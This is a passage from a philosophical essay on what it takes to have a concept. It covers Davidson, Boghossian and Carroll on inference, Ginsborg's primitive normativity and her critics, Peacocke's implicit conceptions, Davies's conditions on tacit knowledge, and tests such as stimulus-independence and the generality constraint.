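For Brandom, treating something as a reason is a practical skill. Speakers keep track of what they and others are committed to, and they can do this long before they can say what a reason is. So Brandom requires less reflection than Sellars does, and Ginsborg thinks he requires too little of the right kind. According to *Ginsborg on a Kantian-Brandomian View of Concepts*, which defends Brandom, she objects that his norms lack the first-person character that Kant's view demands, and that they belong to belief or assertion rather than to concepts as such. The first objection seems fair if other people could hold a speaker to commitments that the speaker has no sense of having.

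Donald Davidson set the bar highest, in the essays *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982):

1. A creature can't believe anything unless it understands that it might be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between true and false beliefs, and so must have the concept of belief.
3. A creature with no beliefs has no concepts.
4. So a creature without the concept of belief doesn't have the concept DOG.

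Davidson supports this with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties it and finds no coin. Davidson thinks that being surprised involves noticing that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. But the man could be surprised because he expected a coin and sees none, and both of those states are about the pocket. Davidson seems to have moved from the fact that beliefs can be false to the claim that believers must know that they can be. If he were right, most three-year-olds would seem to lack beliefs, even about the dogs they talk about, because they fail the standard test of whether a child understands that someone else can have a false belief.

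### Rules for applying rules

Kant thought of concepts as rules, but he saw that knowing a rule isn't enough to apply it. A doctor may know many excellent rules about disease and still fail to see that a patient has the disease they describe. A further rule for applying the first ones wouldn't solve this, because applying it would take judgement too. Kant concluded in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that judgement is a talent that people can practise but can't learn from instructions.

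The difficulty is worse for a concept as basic as DOG. Suppose that to use DOG is to follow the rule "put the dogs together". A child who doesn't yet have DOG can't understand this rule, because the concept is part of it. Rewording the rule as "put the furry barking animals together" only moves the problem to FURRY and BARKING. So if using any concept required first understanding a rule, nobody could acquire a first concept. Fodor found the same circle in appeals to evidence, and it arises here for anyone who explains concepts by rules that thinkers must understand in advance.

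*What Is It to Follow a Rule?* examines the account that people follow a rule when they intend to act in accordance with it and then act on that intention. Paul Boghossian found a regress in this account. The intention is general ("whenever I see a dog, say 'dog'"), so to act on it a person must infer what it requires now. But if inferring is itself a matter of following a rule, the inference needs another general intention, which needs another inference.

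### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Inference alone leads to a similar regress if it requires awareness of reasons. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) argued for the Taking Condition, which says that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that. The condition is attractive because one belief can cause another by accident. A man who believes that every animal in the kennel is a dog and that Rex is in the kennel hasn't inferred that Rex is a dog if a bump on the head causes him to believe it.

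Lewis Carroll published the classic difficulty in 1895, as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. In a version using the kennel example, the tortoise accepts that every animal in the kennel is a dog and that Rex is in the kennel, but doesn't yet accept that Rex is a dog. Achilles asks it to accept that if those two claims are true, then Rex is a dog. The tortoise accepts this too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can add that if all three claims are true, then Rex is a dog, but the tortoise can accept whatever he adds without drawing the conclusion.

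Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, shows that the regress arises even if Achilles adds no premises. Suppose the thinker doesn't believe an extra premise but merely appreciates that the premises support the conclusion. If this appreciation moves the thinker blindly, as the bump on the head did, the Taking Condition has lost its point. If it doesn't, the thinker must also appreciate that the premises together with the first appreciation support the conclusion, and so on without end.

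Marcus stops the regress by making the appreciation part of understanding the premises. He models this on how we recognize contradictions. Anyone who understands "it's raining and it's not raining" well enough to believe it must see that it has to be false, so they don't need a separate thought to reject it. People hold contradictory beliefs only when they fail to bring them together. Marcus describes a professor who learns that school is cancelled and broods over another lost day of writing while packing the children's lunches for school. When someone has both beliefs in mind together, understanding them is enough to see the contradiction. Similarly, someone who has both claims about the kennel in mind already understands enough to conclude that Rex is a dog. *Inference and the taking condition* similarly holds that taking is an aspect of believing and not a further belief.

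Others reject the taking condition itself. Wright (2012) holds that a person infers a conclusion when they accept it for the reason that they accept the premises. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that a thinker need not represent, at the personal level, that the premises support the conclusion. On this view, the thinker treats the premises as supporting the conclusion only in the trivial sense of drawing it from them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum keep the word "taking" but distinguish two forms of it. A thinker *implicitly* takes the premises to support the conclusion when the step follows a rule built into the architecture of their mind, and *explicitly* does so when they are also disposed to endorse the step.

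All of these replies have a thinker move from premises to conclusion at some point without a further thought that licenses the move. That seems unavoidable, and it is a problem for the most demanding grade of reflective access, the grasp of one's grounds as grounds. People can have such a grasp of some of their steps but not all. Marcus's solution also creates a difficulty for a theory of concepts. If thinkers see what follows from a thought because they understand it, they already have the concepts in it, so this kind of awareness can't explain how they came to have them.

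### Ginsborg's middle way

Ginsborg accepts that having a concept takes more than a bare disposition but doesn't require grasping a rule in advance. For her alternative, she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos. The child says "38, 40, 42", and an adult asks whether she should have said 43 instead. If the child learned the series by doing sums, she can answer that 40 and 2 make 42. But she may have learned it as children learn to count by ones, by listening and joining in, and may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Ginsborg finds it plausible that this child would still be surprised, and would insist that 42 "came next". The child takes 42 to fit the numbers she said before, though she can't name a rule that it fits. Ginsborg calls this fit "primitive normativity".

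The same attitude can accompany sorting. A child who doesn't yet have the concept GREEN copies an adult who is putting green things in a box. She puts in a green spoon with a sense that it belongs there, and leaves out a blue one. Ginsborg compares her with a parrot that has learned to say "green". Even if the trainer has used only things that are green, opaque and inedible, the parrot will go on to say "green" to a translucent green cup and a green apple. Its training fits "green, opaque and inedible" just as well as "green", so the parrot's nature determines how it extends the word, and a child's nature likewise determines how she continues sorting.

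An invented concept shows what each half of the account contributes. Let DOW be a concept that applies only to dogs and cows. Some children have met Lassie the collie and a dozen other dogs, and have heard an adult say "dog" each time, but they have never met a cow. Their experience so far fits DOW as well as it fits DOG, just as the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus. The children then see a cow, which DOW applies to and DOG does not.

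| | Leaves the cow out | Groups the cow with Lassie |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the response to fit the earlier ones | Has DOG | Has DOW |
| Merely responds | Has neither concept | Has neither concept |

The columns differ in the child's disposition, which determines what concept she has. Her disposition is how she would respond to animals in general, so her response to one cow isn't conclusive. The rows differ in whether she has a sense of appropriateness, which determines whether she has a concept at all.

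Ginsborg holds that the child's natural disposition leads her to leave the cow out, and that this is why leaving it out strikes her as fitting. Her sense that the cow doesn't belong is not what leads her to leave it out. Grasping a rule about dogs consists in having such a disposition and taking its results to be appropriate, so the child doesn't first grasp the rule and then apply it. This account avoids the circle about rules. It also gives a third option in Fodor's dilemma, since a child can think "this one goes with those" without already thinking "this is a dog" and without responding blindly.

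The account also allows for mistakes. If the child takes a distant calf for a dog and groups it with Lassie, she has done something she isn't disposed to regard as appropriate. The same is true of the woman who forgets to carry and says 115. Salt can't make this kind of mistake, because it has no attitude to its own dissolving.

To have a concept, Ginsborg holds, a child must *take* her responses to be appropriate, and she can do this even if they are not. So the child with DOW can count as having a concept, even though most people would say that she is going on in the wrong way. Ginsborg distinguishes applying a concept correctly from going on as one ought. Someone who really means quus answers correctly, by the standard of what they mean, when they say that 68 and 57 make 5, but they haven't gone on as they ought to from their earlier answers. Likewise, the child who groups the cow with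 Lassie applies DOW correctly but doesn't go on as she ought.

Ginsborg herself says that the account covers only concepts people pick up the way children learn a first language. Someone who stipulates that "\*" shall mean quus won't feel that 5 follows naturally from their earlier answers, but they still grasp quus. The account also has trouble distinguishing TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL, because it relies on dispositions to tell concepts apart, and people with either concept can feel equally sure that each figure belongs.

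### What the critics make of it

Thornton finds two incompatible ideas in Ginsborg's descriptions. Ginsborg writes that the counting child may have no conception of what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38", but also that the child insists that 42 "belonged" after 40, which seems to involve some sort of conception. Thornton argues that if the child has no conception of what she is doing, nothing separates her from someone who merely happens to act in accordance with a rule. If she has a "local" conception, one that she can show by example but can't put into general terms, this distinguishes her from the parrot. But Kripke's sceptic can then ask whether her examples expressed the ordinary conception or a deviant one, and Ginsborg no longer has a reply.

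Thornton prefers the local conception. A child's conception of green might cover bright toys but leave her undecided about bottle glass and very dark leaves, and she could later extend it to match what adults mean by "green". This is a believable account of how children learn, but as Thornton admits, a local conception is already conceptual, so it can't explain how a creature with no concepts acquires any.

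Ginsborg can partly resist the choice. She allows that a child might see things as similar without seeing any particular respect in which they are, and a child could take a spoon to belong in the box in the same unspecific way. But she denies that seeing similarity is enough, because the child must also take going on in the same way to be appropriate. Thornton replies that fitting in is no better, since a rule might require the next item to stand out. This reply seems to confuse two senses of "fit", resembling the other items and being the appropriate choice. In a game of odd one out, the item that looks different from the others is the appropriate one to choose.

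Verheggen raises a different objection. For Ginsborg, taking 42 to be appropriate doesn't involve thinking that a child who says 43 has made a *mistake*, since that child might be saying words at random. Ginsborg needs this because she explains correctness in terms of appropriateness, and her explanation would otherwise be circular. But someone who understands a word must grasp the difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly, and Verheggen doesn't see how a sense of appropriateness that lacks this contrast could turn into one that has it. Verheggen thinks speakers must be aware, perhaps inarticulately, that their words have conditions of correct application. This demands more of speakers than Ginsborg's account does, and it explains less, because speakers must already have some grasp of meaning.

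Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, disputes that Ginsborg's account escapes Kripke's sceptic. One worry is that the sceptic could ask whether the child means "appropriate" or "quappropriate". Ginsborg answers that the child never gave herself the rule "go on appropriately", so it doesn't matter what she once meant by the word. Lauer (2020), in *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge*, uses Kripke's dilemma to derive a test that any normative theory of concepts must pass, and argues that two of Ginsborg's core claims each make her theory fail it.

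The objection in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) that matters most for non-reflective representations is that Ginsborg wrongly denies that a speaker's understanding guides their use of a word. In her account, natural dispositions do all the guiding, and a sense of appropriateness accompanies the response. She says this sense makes a difference to a child's behaviour, but she explains the difference only with a metaphor, that the child doesn't respond "blindly". If the sense of appropriateness never affects what the child does next, it is hard to see why it should turn a skill into a concept.

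### Whether the sense of fit needs a concept or a report

A child who takes 42 to be appropriate seems to be thinking *this is appropriate*, and that thought contains the concept APPROPRIATE. Ginsborg concedes this but treats APPROPRIATE as a special case, because grasping it doesn't seem to depend on being able to go on from earlier uses of a word. She therefore describes her account as only partly reductive, since it explains DOG and GREEN in simpler terms but leaves at least one attitude unexplained.

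That may be acceptable in an answer to Kripke. It is harder to accept in a theory of what having a concept consists in, because the theory now has an exception and no account of how a child comes by it. One could try to do without the exception. A toddler who knows a nursery rhyme may protest when her father sings a wrong note, and it seems excessive to credit her with the thought that the note is inappropriate. Perhaps the note just jars, but that feeling may only be displeasure at something unfamiliar. Ginsborg's opponents say much the same about the counting child, whose confidence they attribute to feelings such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. If the sense of fit has enough content to be a judgement about what is appropriate, it seems to need a concept, and if it has less, it is unclear why it is a sense of *appropriateness*.

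A child can have the awareness Ginsborg requires without being able to report it. The counting child can say that 42 comes next, but that is a remark about the numbers and not about her own state. The child with the spoons says nothing, and neither child can give her grounds. They need an attitude to their own performance, which they can have without any access to the state that produces the performance. Ginsborg even grants that a representation of the add-two rule might exist in the counting child's cognitive system and explain why she says "42". She denies only that the child's confidence could rest on it, since the child has no access to it. So on her view a non-reflective representation can help explain why someone responds in the way distinctive of DOG, but it does not give them the concept unless they also have a sense that their responses fit.

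A system could therefore have the sense of appropriateness without being able to report it, but it would be difficult to tell whether it did. Ginsborg's evidence is the child's surprise when someone suggests 43. But a kennel door could have an alarm that rings whenever it opens for something other than a dog, and nobody would say that the door was surprised. Ginsborg admits that she can't definitively rule out that the child is only a more refined parrot or, at the other extreme, that the child grasps the rule and can't express it. She prefers her own description mainly because it helps with the problem about meaning.

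### Infants and animals

A common objection to all these views is that they deny concepts to creatures that plainly have them. A dog that waits at the door at six o'clock, or a baby who reaches for a bottle rather than a block, seems to be thinking about something. The objection is strong against Davidson, who accepted that animals without language have no beliefs, and against anyone who treats Sellars's requirement for knowledge as a requirement for having concepts.

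One reply is that these philosophers deny the dog only concepts of the kind that involves reasons, so it can still have concepts in the psychological sense, or in a looser sense such as Crary's. On this reading their view no longer belittles the dog, but those who give this reply concede that a creature can do much of what looks like thinking without being aware of its own concept use.

Ginsborg's view more readily allows that animals could have concepts, because her sense of fit requires neither language nor a grasp of reasons. She attributes this sense to children and not to the parrot, but her account doesn't imply that only humans can have it. *Animal Normativity* (2019) develops one account of animal norms from her notion and compares it with the conjecture that some animals have simple thoughts about how things should be or how one should act. Whether an animal has this sense depends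 on what it does when a response goes wrong. In comparing the child with the parrot, Ginsborg assumes that the parrot lacks it but offers no evidence.

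## Implicit conceptions and tacit knowledge

Ginsborg gives hidden representations only a supporting role in having a concept. Peacocke and Martin Davies give them a larger role. Peacocke holds that an implicit conception can both explain a person's judgements and make them rational. Davies sets conditions for saying that a hidden rule operates in a system rather than merely describing its behaviour.

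### Understanding before definition

In 1992 Peacocke tied concepts to steps that a thinker finds primitively compelling. He later decided that this was incomplete, because people who have a concept can often see that a principle about it is correct the first time they hear it. Suppose a child who can count accepts that 0 is a number and that adding 1 to any number gives another number. Someone asks her whether there could be a number that nobody would ever reach by counting up from 0, and she says no once she understands the question. Her answer doesn't follow from the two principles, which would still hold if there were extra numbers that counting never reached, each followed by another extra number.

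A defender of the 1992 approach could add her answer to the list of compelling steps, but the list would grow with every new question she could answer, and nothing would explain why its items belonged together. Peacocke's explanation is that she has an implicit conception with roughly this content: 0 is a number, whatever comes next after a number is a number, and nothing else is. She has never stated this to herself, but it guided her counting and now guides her answer. According to Witmer's (2009) review of Peacocke's 2008 book *Truly Understood*, this ability to recognise new principles was an important reason for Peacocke's change of mind.

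The content of an implicit conception helps give what Peacocke calls the concept's rule of reference, the condition something must meet for the concept to apply to it. SQUARE and REGULAR DIAMOND apply to the same figures, but Verdejo (2018) explains in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* that on Peacocke's view a person can know the rule for one without knowing the rule for the other. Peacocke could separate TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL in the same way.

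The rule also helps to explain which judgements are reasonable. If a number is whatever counting from 0 can reach, it is reasonable to deny that any number lies out of reach. When the child thinks about the question, her implicit conception makes one answer strike her as right, without her reciting the rule and deducing the answer from it. Her answer is more than a good guess, because the same rule makes it reasonable.

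Peacocke's best-known example comes from the history of calculus. Newton and Leibniz could both work out how steep a curve is at a single point. For the curve y = x², the average steepness between x = 3 and a nearby point x = 3 + h is

((3 + h)² − 3²) / h = (6h + h²) / h = 6 + h.

In effect, they then discarded the h and answered 6. The answer is right, but neither could justify it properly. If h is zero, the division makes no sense, and if it isn't zero, the answer should be 6 + h. Mathematicians had no satisfactory definition of a limit until the nineteenth century. By that definition, the ratio has the limit 6 if, for every ε greater than zero, there is a δ greater than zero such that the ratio is within ε of 6 whenever h is within δ of zero but not equal to it. In this example δ can equal ε, and h never has to be zero.

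Peacocke thinks Newton and Leibniz had the concept LIMIT before anyone could define it. On his view, their implicit conception explains the answers they gave, and their talk of vanishing or infinitely small quantities described it poorly. If he is right, the person sorting photographs could have DOG in much the same way, by drawing on a condition they can't state.

A sceptic might reply that Newton and Leibniz had only a technique that worked, since a pupil can learn by rote to discard the h. But they invented the technique and extended it to curves that nobody had taught them about, which suggests that they understood something. It is less clear that they understood exactly what the later definition captures. In the nineteenth century mathematicians described unbroken curves so jagged that they have no slope at any point, and I doubt that anything in Newton's mind settled what to say about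 those. Verdejo argues, against Peacocke's earlier writings, that people have indefinitely many concepts they only partly understand. If LIMIT was one of Newton's, his implicit conception may not have been enough to make his concept LIMIT and not some near relative of it. (Verdejo notes that Peacocke's later work seems to allow for partial understanding.)

### What explains the implicit conception

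An implicit conception has a content that seems to involve concepts. Peacocke's account of OVAL, as Witmer presents it, requires a thinker to know that being oval is being the same shape as things "of this sort", where "this sort" draws on an ability to recognise ovals by sight. So the thinker also needs the concept SAME SHAPE. If having that concept takes a further implicit conception, with further concepts in it, the explanation either goes on forever or returns to a concept it has already used. The explanation of CONJUNCTION is immediately circular, because the rule that "*p* and *q*" is true when *p* is true and *q* is true itself uses conjunction.

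Peacocke accepts this circularity, so he gives up his 1992 requirement that an account of grasping a concept not mention that concept within the thinker's attitudes. He argues that people can still check the resulting accounts. Anyone who has the concept NUMBER can work out what it would be reasonable for someone who knew the rule to say about a new case, and then see whether the child says it.

Witmer agrees that such accounts aren't empty, but thinks that Peacocke is no longer explaining what having a concept consists in. Knowing the rule for OVAL already requires having OVAL, so it is true but trivial that a person has OVAL if and only if they know its rule. Peacocke's account of PAIN raises the same difficulty. On this account, to think that someone else is in pain is to think that they are in the same state as oneself when one is in pain. Peacocke concedes that "same state" has to mean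 "same *conscious* state", and Witmer asks why a theory can presuppose a grasp of that notion but not of PAIN itself.

Peacocke also suggests that having a concept may require that subpersonal representations explain some of the thinker's uses of it. These representations would realise the implicit conception. The visual system can represent retinal disparity without anyone grasping the concept RETINAL DISPARITY. If the subpersonal representations can likewise represent ovals without anyone first grasping their content, the regress ends with them. But Witmer points out that we would then learn from psychology only which states realise implicit conceptions, not what a state must do to count as one. Fodor left the same gap when he wrote of a representation that plays "the right kind" of causal role.

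Toribio (1998), in *Implicit conception of implicit conceptions*, proposes to end the regress at the level of the person. Peacocke had argued that no theory could explain concepts purely by the role they play in a person's own thinking. Toribio replies that the abilities that led Peacocke to posit implicit conceptions depend on practical inferences the person makes, and that this inferential role is the implicit conception. The child's conception of number would then consist in how she continues counting, rejects wrong answers and acts on right ones, with no further state whose content she had to grasp.

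This reply is simple, but it makes the child's answer to the new question harder to explain. If her inferential role includes giving that answer, the role can't also explain why she gives it. If the role covers only what she did before, it seems to leave the answer open, as the two principles about counting did. Toribio could say that the child's practical inferences carry her from the old cases to the new one. But those would have to be inferences about *numbers*, and Fodor would ask how she could make them without the concept NUMBER.

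### Inferences that nobody makes

If a hidden state explains judgements through reasoning, someone or something has to do the reasoning. Psychologists have faced this problem since the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz explained perception by unconscious inference. Suppose a dog takes up 2 degrees of someone's view at 20 metres and 4 degrees at 10 metres, but looks the same size at both distances. A standard explanation is that the visual system multiplies the angle by the apparent distance, gets 40 both times, and infers that the dog's size hasn't changed.

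In *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, Ludwig and Munroe deny that the visual system infers anything. They argue that a subject must meet a loose form of the Taking Condition to make an inference, and that following a rule can be enough to meet it. A person looking at a dog doesn't meet it, because she has no access to the premises and may not know what an angle is. So the inference would need another subject, a small agent inside her called a homunculus.

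The homunculus would need beliefs, and Ludwig and Munroe think that a state counts as a belief only if it can guide the actions of a creature with preferences. The visual system has a function, but that isn't enough to give it preferences, since the heart has a function too and nobody thinks it has preferences. The homunculus would also need the concepts ANGLE, DISTANCE and PRODUCT. A vision scientist has PRODUCT partly because she can use it for other tasks, such as working out the floor area of a kennel, whereas the visual system multiplies only for its own narrow purpose, if it multiplies at all.

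Even if there were a homunculus that met these conditions, it would have to be able to think. Ludwig and Munroe pose a dilemma about how to explain that:

1. If further homunculi explain how it thinks, the same problem arises for them, and nobody ever explains how thinking is possible.
2. If a mechanism that makes no inferences explains how it thinks, such a mechanism could have explained the person's abilities in the first place.
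3. So subpersonal inferences either start a regress or are dispensable.

Dennett once proposed that the regress is harmless, because the homunculi at each level can be stupider than those above, until a machine can do their jobs. Ludwig and Munroe reply that even a stupid agent needs concepts and beliefs to make the simplest inference. They also doubt that the inferences would get simpler at lower levels, since theorists describe them using the same sophisticated concepts.

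The dilemma is a serious problem for Peacocke if someone has to *reason from* an implicit conception. If the child reasons from it, she must already grasp its content, and if a part of her does, that part must have concepts of its own. He does better to say that the conception guides her judgement without being anyone's premise. Ludwig and Munroe could then call the conception dispensable, but that objection seems weaker to me. Chemistry explains how heart muscle contracts, but it is still true and useful to know that blood reaches the feet because the heart pumps it. Similarly, one state might explain both the child's counting and her answer to the new question, and a description of each nerve cell involved might not reveal that connection.

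Ludwig and Munroe accept something close to this. They think talk of unconscious inference helps scientists predict illusions and describes at a high level how a perceptual system works. But they doubt that the states it refers to are genuine representations. They note that matching something's structure isn't enough to represent it, since the cars in one row of a car park may match those in the next without either row representing the other. Their view allows that a structure could explain many responses at once even though nothing in the system reasons with it.

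### Davies's three conditions

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, introduces Davies's account of tacit knowledge by distinguishing three ways a system can relate to a rule. A system *merely conforms* to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever goes on inside. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to "pointy ears mean cat" and also to "slit pupils mean cat". A system has *explicit knowledge* of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and retrieves it when needed, as some older AI programs do. *Tacit knowledge* lies between the two. The system contains no statement of the rule, but a single causal structure produces the responses that the rule describes.

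The philosopher W. V. Quine had challenged the idea of such unstated rules. If several rules fit everything a speaker does, and the speaker can't state any of them, why suppose that one of them guides the speaker and the others don't? Davies answers with three conditions on what happens inside the system:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, so one can say which transitions share a pattern of meaning.
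- *Causal systematicity*: wherever transitions share such a pattern, one component of the system helps to produce all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that share the pattern also share a physical or formal property, and this property is what engages the common component.

Imagine two machines that work with nine sentences, made from the names "Rex", "Fido" and "Lassie" and the verbs "barks", "sleeps" and "eats". Given a sentence, each machine picks the matching picture. The lookup machine stores nine pairs of sentences and pictures. The other machine has a component for each of the six words and a seventh that combines their results. (Gareth Evans used a similar example, with ten names and ten predicates, for which the numbers are 100 and 21.)

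Both machines always pick the right picture, so both conform to the rule that "Rex" stands for Rex. Both also satisfy the condition of semantic description. But only the second has a component that helps to produce all three answers about Rex, and only there do the letters R-e-x engage such a component. So only the second has tacit knowledge of the rule. Their correct answers can't reveal this, but damage, correction and further training can:

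| What happens to the machine | Lookup machine | Machine with shared components |
|---|---|---|
| The entry for "Rex barks", or the component for "Rex", breaks | Fails on "Rex barks" only | Fails on all three sentences about Rex |
| A teacher corrects "Rex barks" so that it goes with a picture of Rex howling | Changes that answer only | Changes its answers to "Fido barks" and "Lassie barks" too |
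| A teacher adds the sentence "Toto sleeps" and its picture | Can handle one new sentence | Can also handle "Toto barks" and "Toto eats" |

The second row assumes that the machine with shared components revises its component for "barks" and leaves the one for "Rex" alone.

A single breakdown proves little, because the lookup machine might store its three entries about Rex side by side. One knock would then destroy them all and make it look as if the machine had a component for "Rex", but correcting one entry would still leave the others unchanged. It therefore makes sense to look at several kinds of change, as Evans did. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, reports that Evans wanted tacit knowledge to explain how speakers acquire, lose and revise their understanding of a language. Evans thought of tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions,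 whereas Davies identifies it with the structure underlying them.

The three conditions are precise enough for researchers to test. Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed representations could satisfy the third, but Budding argues that large language models satisfy a looser version. The conditions are also easy to satisfy. In a pocket calculator, the same circuit may carry the 1 in 68 + 57 and in 28 + 15, and the same pattern of voltages may engage it each time. If so, the calculator has tacit knowledge of a rule for carrying, but it doesn't have the concept ADDITION. Budding notes that a speaker may likewise tacitly know a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it.

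### Whose state it is

Davies avoids Fodor's charge of circularity because he doesn't presuppose the concept. Engineers use REX to describe what the machine's components do, but the machine doesn't need it. However, tacit knowledge, like the calculator's states, doesn't amount to having a concept. Peacocke's implicit conceptions do, because they have the right content and make the thinker's judgements reasonable, but his account presupposes that the thinker has the concept.

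The two accounts also locate the hidden state differently. Peacocke attributes the implicit conception to the thinker, although subpersonal states may realise it. Davies's three conditions concern a system and its components, and they can hold where there is no thinker. According to Drayson, subpersonal theories can set aside the usual requirements on having concepts, because the states they describe also have non-semantic properties, such as the shape of a symbol, that drive the computation. A theory that attributes the state to the person has to explain how someone can grasp a content they can't put into words. Writing about skills, the philosopher Jason Stanley suggests that a pianist can think "*this* is the way to play 'Moon River'" while playing it. A dog sorter could likewise think "dogs are animals like *these*", much as Peacocke's thinker picks out ovals as things of "this sort".

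One could combine the accounts by letting a structure of Davies's kind realise an implicit conception of Peacocke's kind. A person would then have DOG when a single structure that represents dogs explains their judgements about dogs. The concept would belong to the whole person, who makes the judgements, even though the structure is only a part of them. This would exclude calculators, because they don't judge anything. It would also explain why the child who reaches for the nearer toy lacks RETINAL DISPARITY. Her representation of disparity explains her judgements about which toy is nearer, but she makes no judgements about disparity.

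The problem for the combined account is that a person who makes judgements *about dogs*, as such, already has the concept DOG. A defender has to say that the judgements are about dogs because the structure behind them represents dogs, and not the other way round. I think this is the most promising way to ground a concept in a non-reflective representation. But it assumes that the creature can judge, and it still needs an account of how a structure that merely guides sorting differs from one that supplies the content of a judgement.

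### Knowledge within the reach of reason

Waights Hickman offers one way to tell whether a hidden state belongs to the thinker, although she writes about knowledge of word meanings, not concepts in general. She holds that speakers have *implicit* knowledge of their language, which they can't put into words but can use as a reason, alongside their other beliefs and desires. She contrasts it with *tacit* knowledge, which speakers can neither express nor reason with.

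The contrast depends on Evans's test that a genuine belief can serve any number of projects. Someone who believes that a dog bites may cross the road, warn a neighbour or buy the dog to guard a warehouse. Evans thought that what a speaker knows about the rules of meaning is used only for speaking and understanding, and so isn't a genuine belief. Crispin Wright asked which desires such knowledge could combine with.

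Waights Hickman answers with examples. David wants to arrange with Natalia to buy their friend Jane a surprise present, but Jane is sitting with them. Jane speaks only English, so David suggests going to the market to look for a "regalo", Spanish for "gift". His knowledge of the word guides his choice, together with his beliefs about who speaks Spanish and his wish to keep the secret without being rude. Waights Hickman argues that only a fact a person knows can guide them in this way. If a mother falsely believes that the ice on a pond is thick, and lies to her son that it is thin, he may stay off the ice. But its thinness isn't his reason, because he doesn't know that it is thin.

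The example answers Wright's question about desires, but David could *say* that "regalo" means gift, so his knowledge is explicit. The sentence "John saw the man with binoculars" is a better case for implicit knowledge. Speakers notice that either man could have the binoculars, and they may pause at the right place to suggest one reading, although few could state the principle that distinguishes the two. They are at least using their sensitivity to how the parts of the sentence combine to get across the meaning they intend. It is harder to tell whether they know the principle itself or only its results in particular sentences.

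Some of Waights Hickman's opponents, such as Jennifer Hornsby, say that fluent speakers simply hear the meaning in the words and don't rely on knowledge of what the words mean. Waights Hickman replies that people often rely on knowledge without attending to it. A chess player absorbed in strategy doesn't think about how rooks move. But if someone asks why she didn't move her rook diagonally to win a piece, her reason is that the rules forbid it.

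Wright imagined small children who learn to play chess well before they can speak. They respond inventively to positions they have never seen, and in Waights Hickman's version they also correct any illegal move. She credits them with knowing the rules, even though they may lack the concepts to state them. On this view, people can reason with knowledge they have no reflective access to. Ginsborg would also take the children's corrections as a sign that they think some moves fit and others don't.

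This doesn't remove the circle in Peacocke's account. Knowing that "regalo" means gift requires the concept GIFT, so such knowledge can't explain how someone acquires it. But the test is useful for deciding whether a state is available to the thinker. Suppose the person with the photographs wants to trick a friend and picks out the fox most likely to pass for a dog. They are using their sensitivity to dogs for a new purpose, though they still can't explain how they recognise one. That is some evidence that they can reason with that sensitivity. However, they may be relying only on how doglike each picture looks, while the state that makes it look that way remains as isolated as the child's representation of retinal disparity.

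## What separates a concept from other internal representations

Someone who picks out the fox most likely to pass for a dog is using their sensitivity to dogs for a new purpose, but a child can't do anything similar with her representation of retinal disparity. This looks like the difference between a concept and a mere representation, though "using it for a new purpose" is vague. Philosophers have proposed several more precise tests, most of which don't mention awareness.

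### Thinking about absent dogs

A rabbit might have an internal state that switches on when a dog comes into view and off when the dog leaves. That state can make the rabbit run, but it can't help the rabbit plan a route around the dog's farm while the dog is out of sight. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, holds that concepts must be stimulus-independent, meaning that a thinker can use them when nothing in the surroundings prompts it. Camp emphasizes means-end reasoning, because a creature that works out how to reach a goal has to represent something that isn't yet the case. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, thinks this unprompted use is just as important as categorization, which gets more attention because experiments need a stimulus for people to respond to.

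Camp's test requires a creature to use a representation when the stimulus is absent. Retinal disparity fails, since the visual system represents it only while images are reaching both eyes. But passing the test doesn't require reflective access. A person can plan a walk around an out-of-sight farm dog without thinking about their own thinking. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while it explored tended to fire together again while it slept. That activity alone doesn't pass Camp's test, because the creature itself has to use the representation.

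Quilty-Dunn rejects the condition altogether, holding that concepts are representations of a certain sort and that having one requires no particular mental ability. Quilty-Dunn argues that perception already represents objects in structures built out of concepts, and that these structures develop before a creature can use them in inference. A baby might then have a concept that works only while the object is in view. This position is coherent, but its defenders must explain what sort of representation counts as a concept without mentioning what the representation enables the baby to do.

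### Putting thoughts together in new ways

Gareth Evans's generality constraint is one attempt to distinguish concepts from other internal representations. If someone can think that Fido is hungry and that the kettle is hot, they can also think that Fido is hot. Under this constraint, a person who could think "Fido is hungry" but couldn't think of anything else as hungry would not have the concept HUNGRY. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, which may include "the kettle is hungry".

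The visual system's states also recombine, but only in limited ways. Disparities combine freely with positions, since the system can represent the same disparity at the top left of the view or at the bottom right. But they combine with nothing else, so the system cannot represent that Granny's optician measures disparity. Similarly, a returning honeybee forager's dance can pair many directions with many distances, but it cannot represent that the beekeeper is late. The constraint requires general-purpose combination, which Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, distinguishes from this "special-purpose compositionality."

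General-purpose combination doesn't require reflective access either. The constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, and a four-year-old can satisfy much of it without noticing that her thoughts have parts. Shea points out that a definition of "concept" based on this ability alone would cover young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals. A definition that also required working memory, control of attention and monitoring would cover fewer but explain more of what adults can do. He doesn't insist on either definition, but asks theorists to say which abilities they mean and what those abilities explain.

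### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

A representation that combines with every other one is also likely to be useful in reasoning about any subject. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses this to distinguish beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

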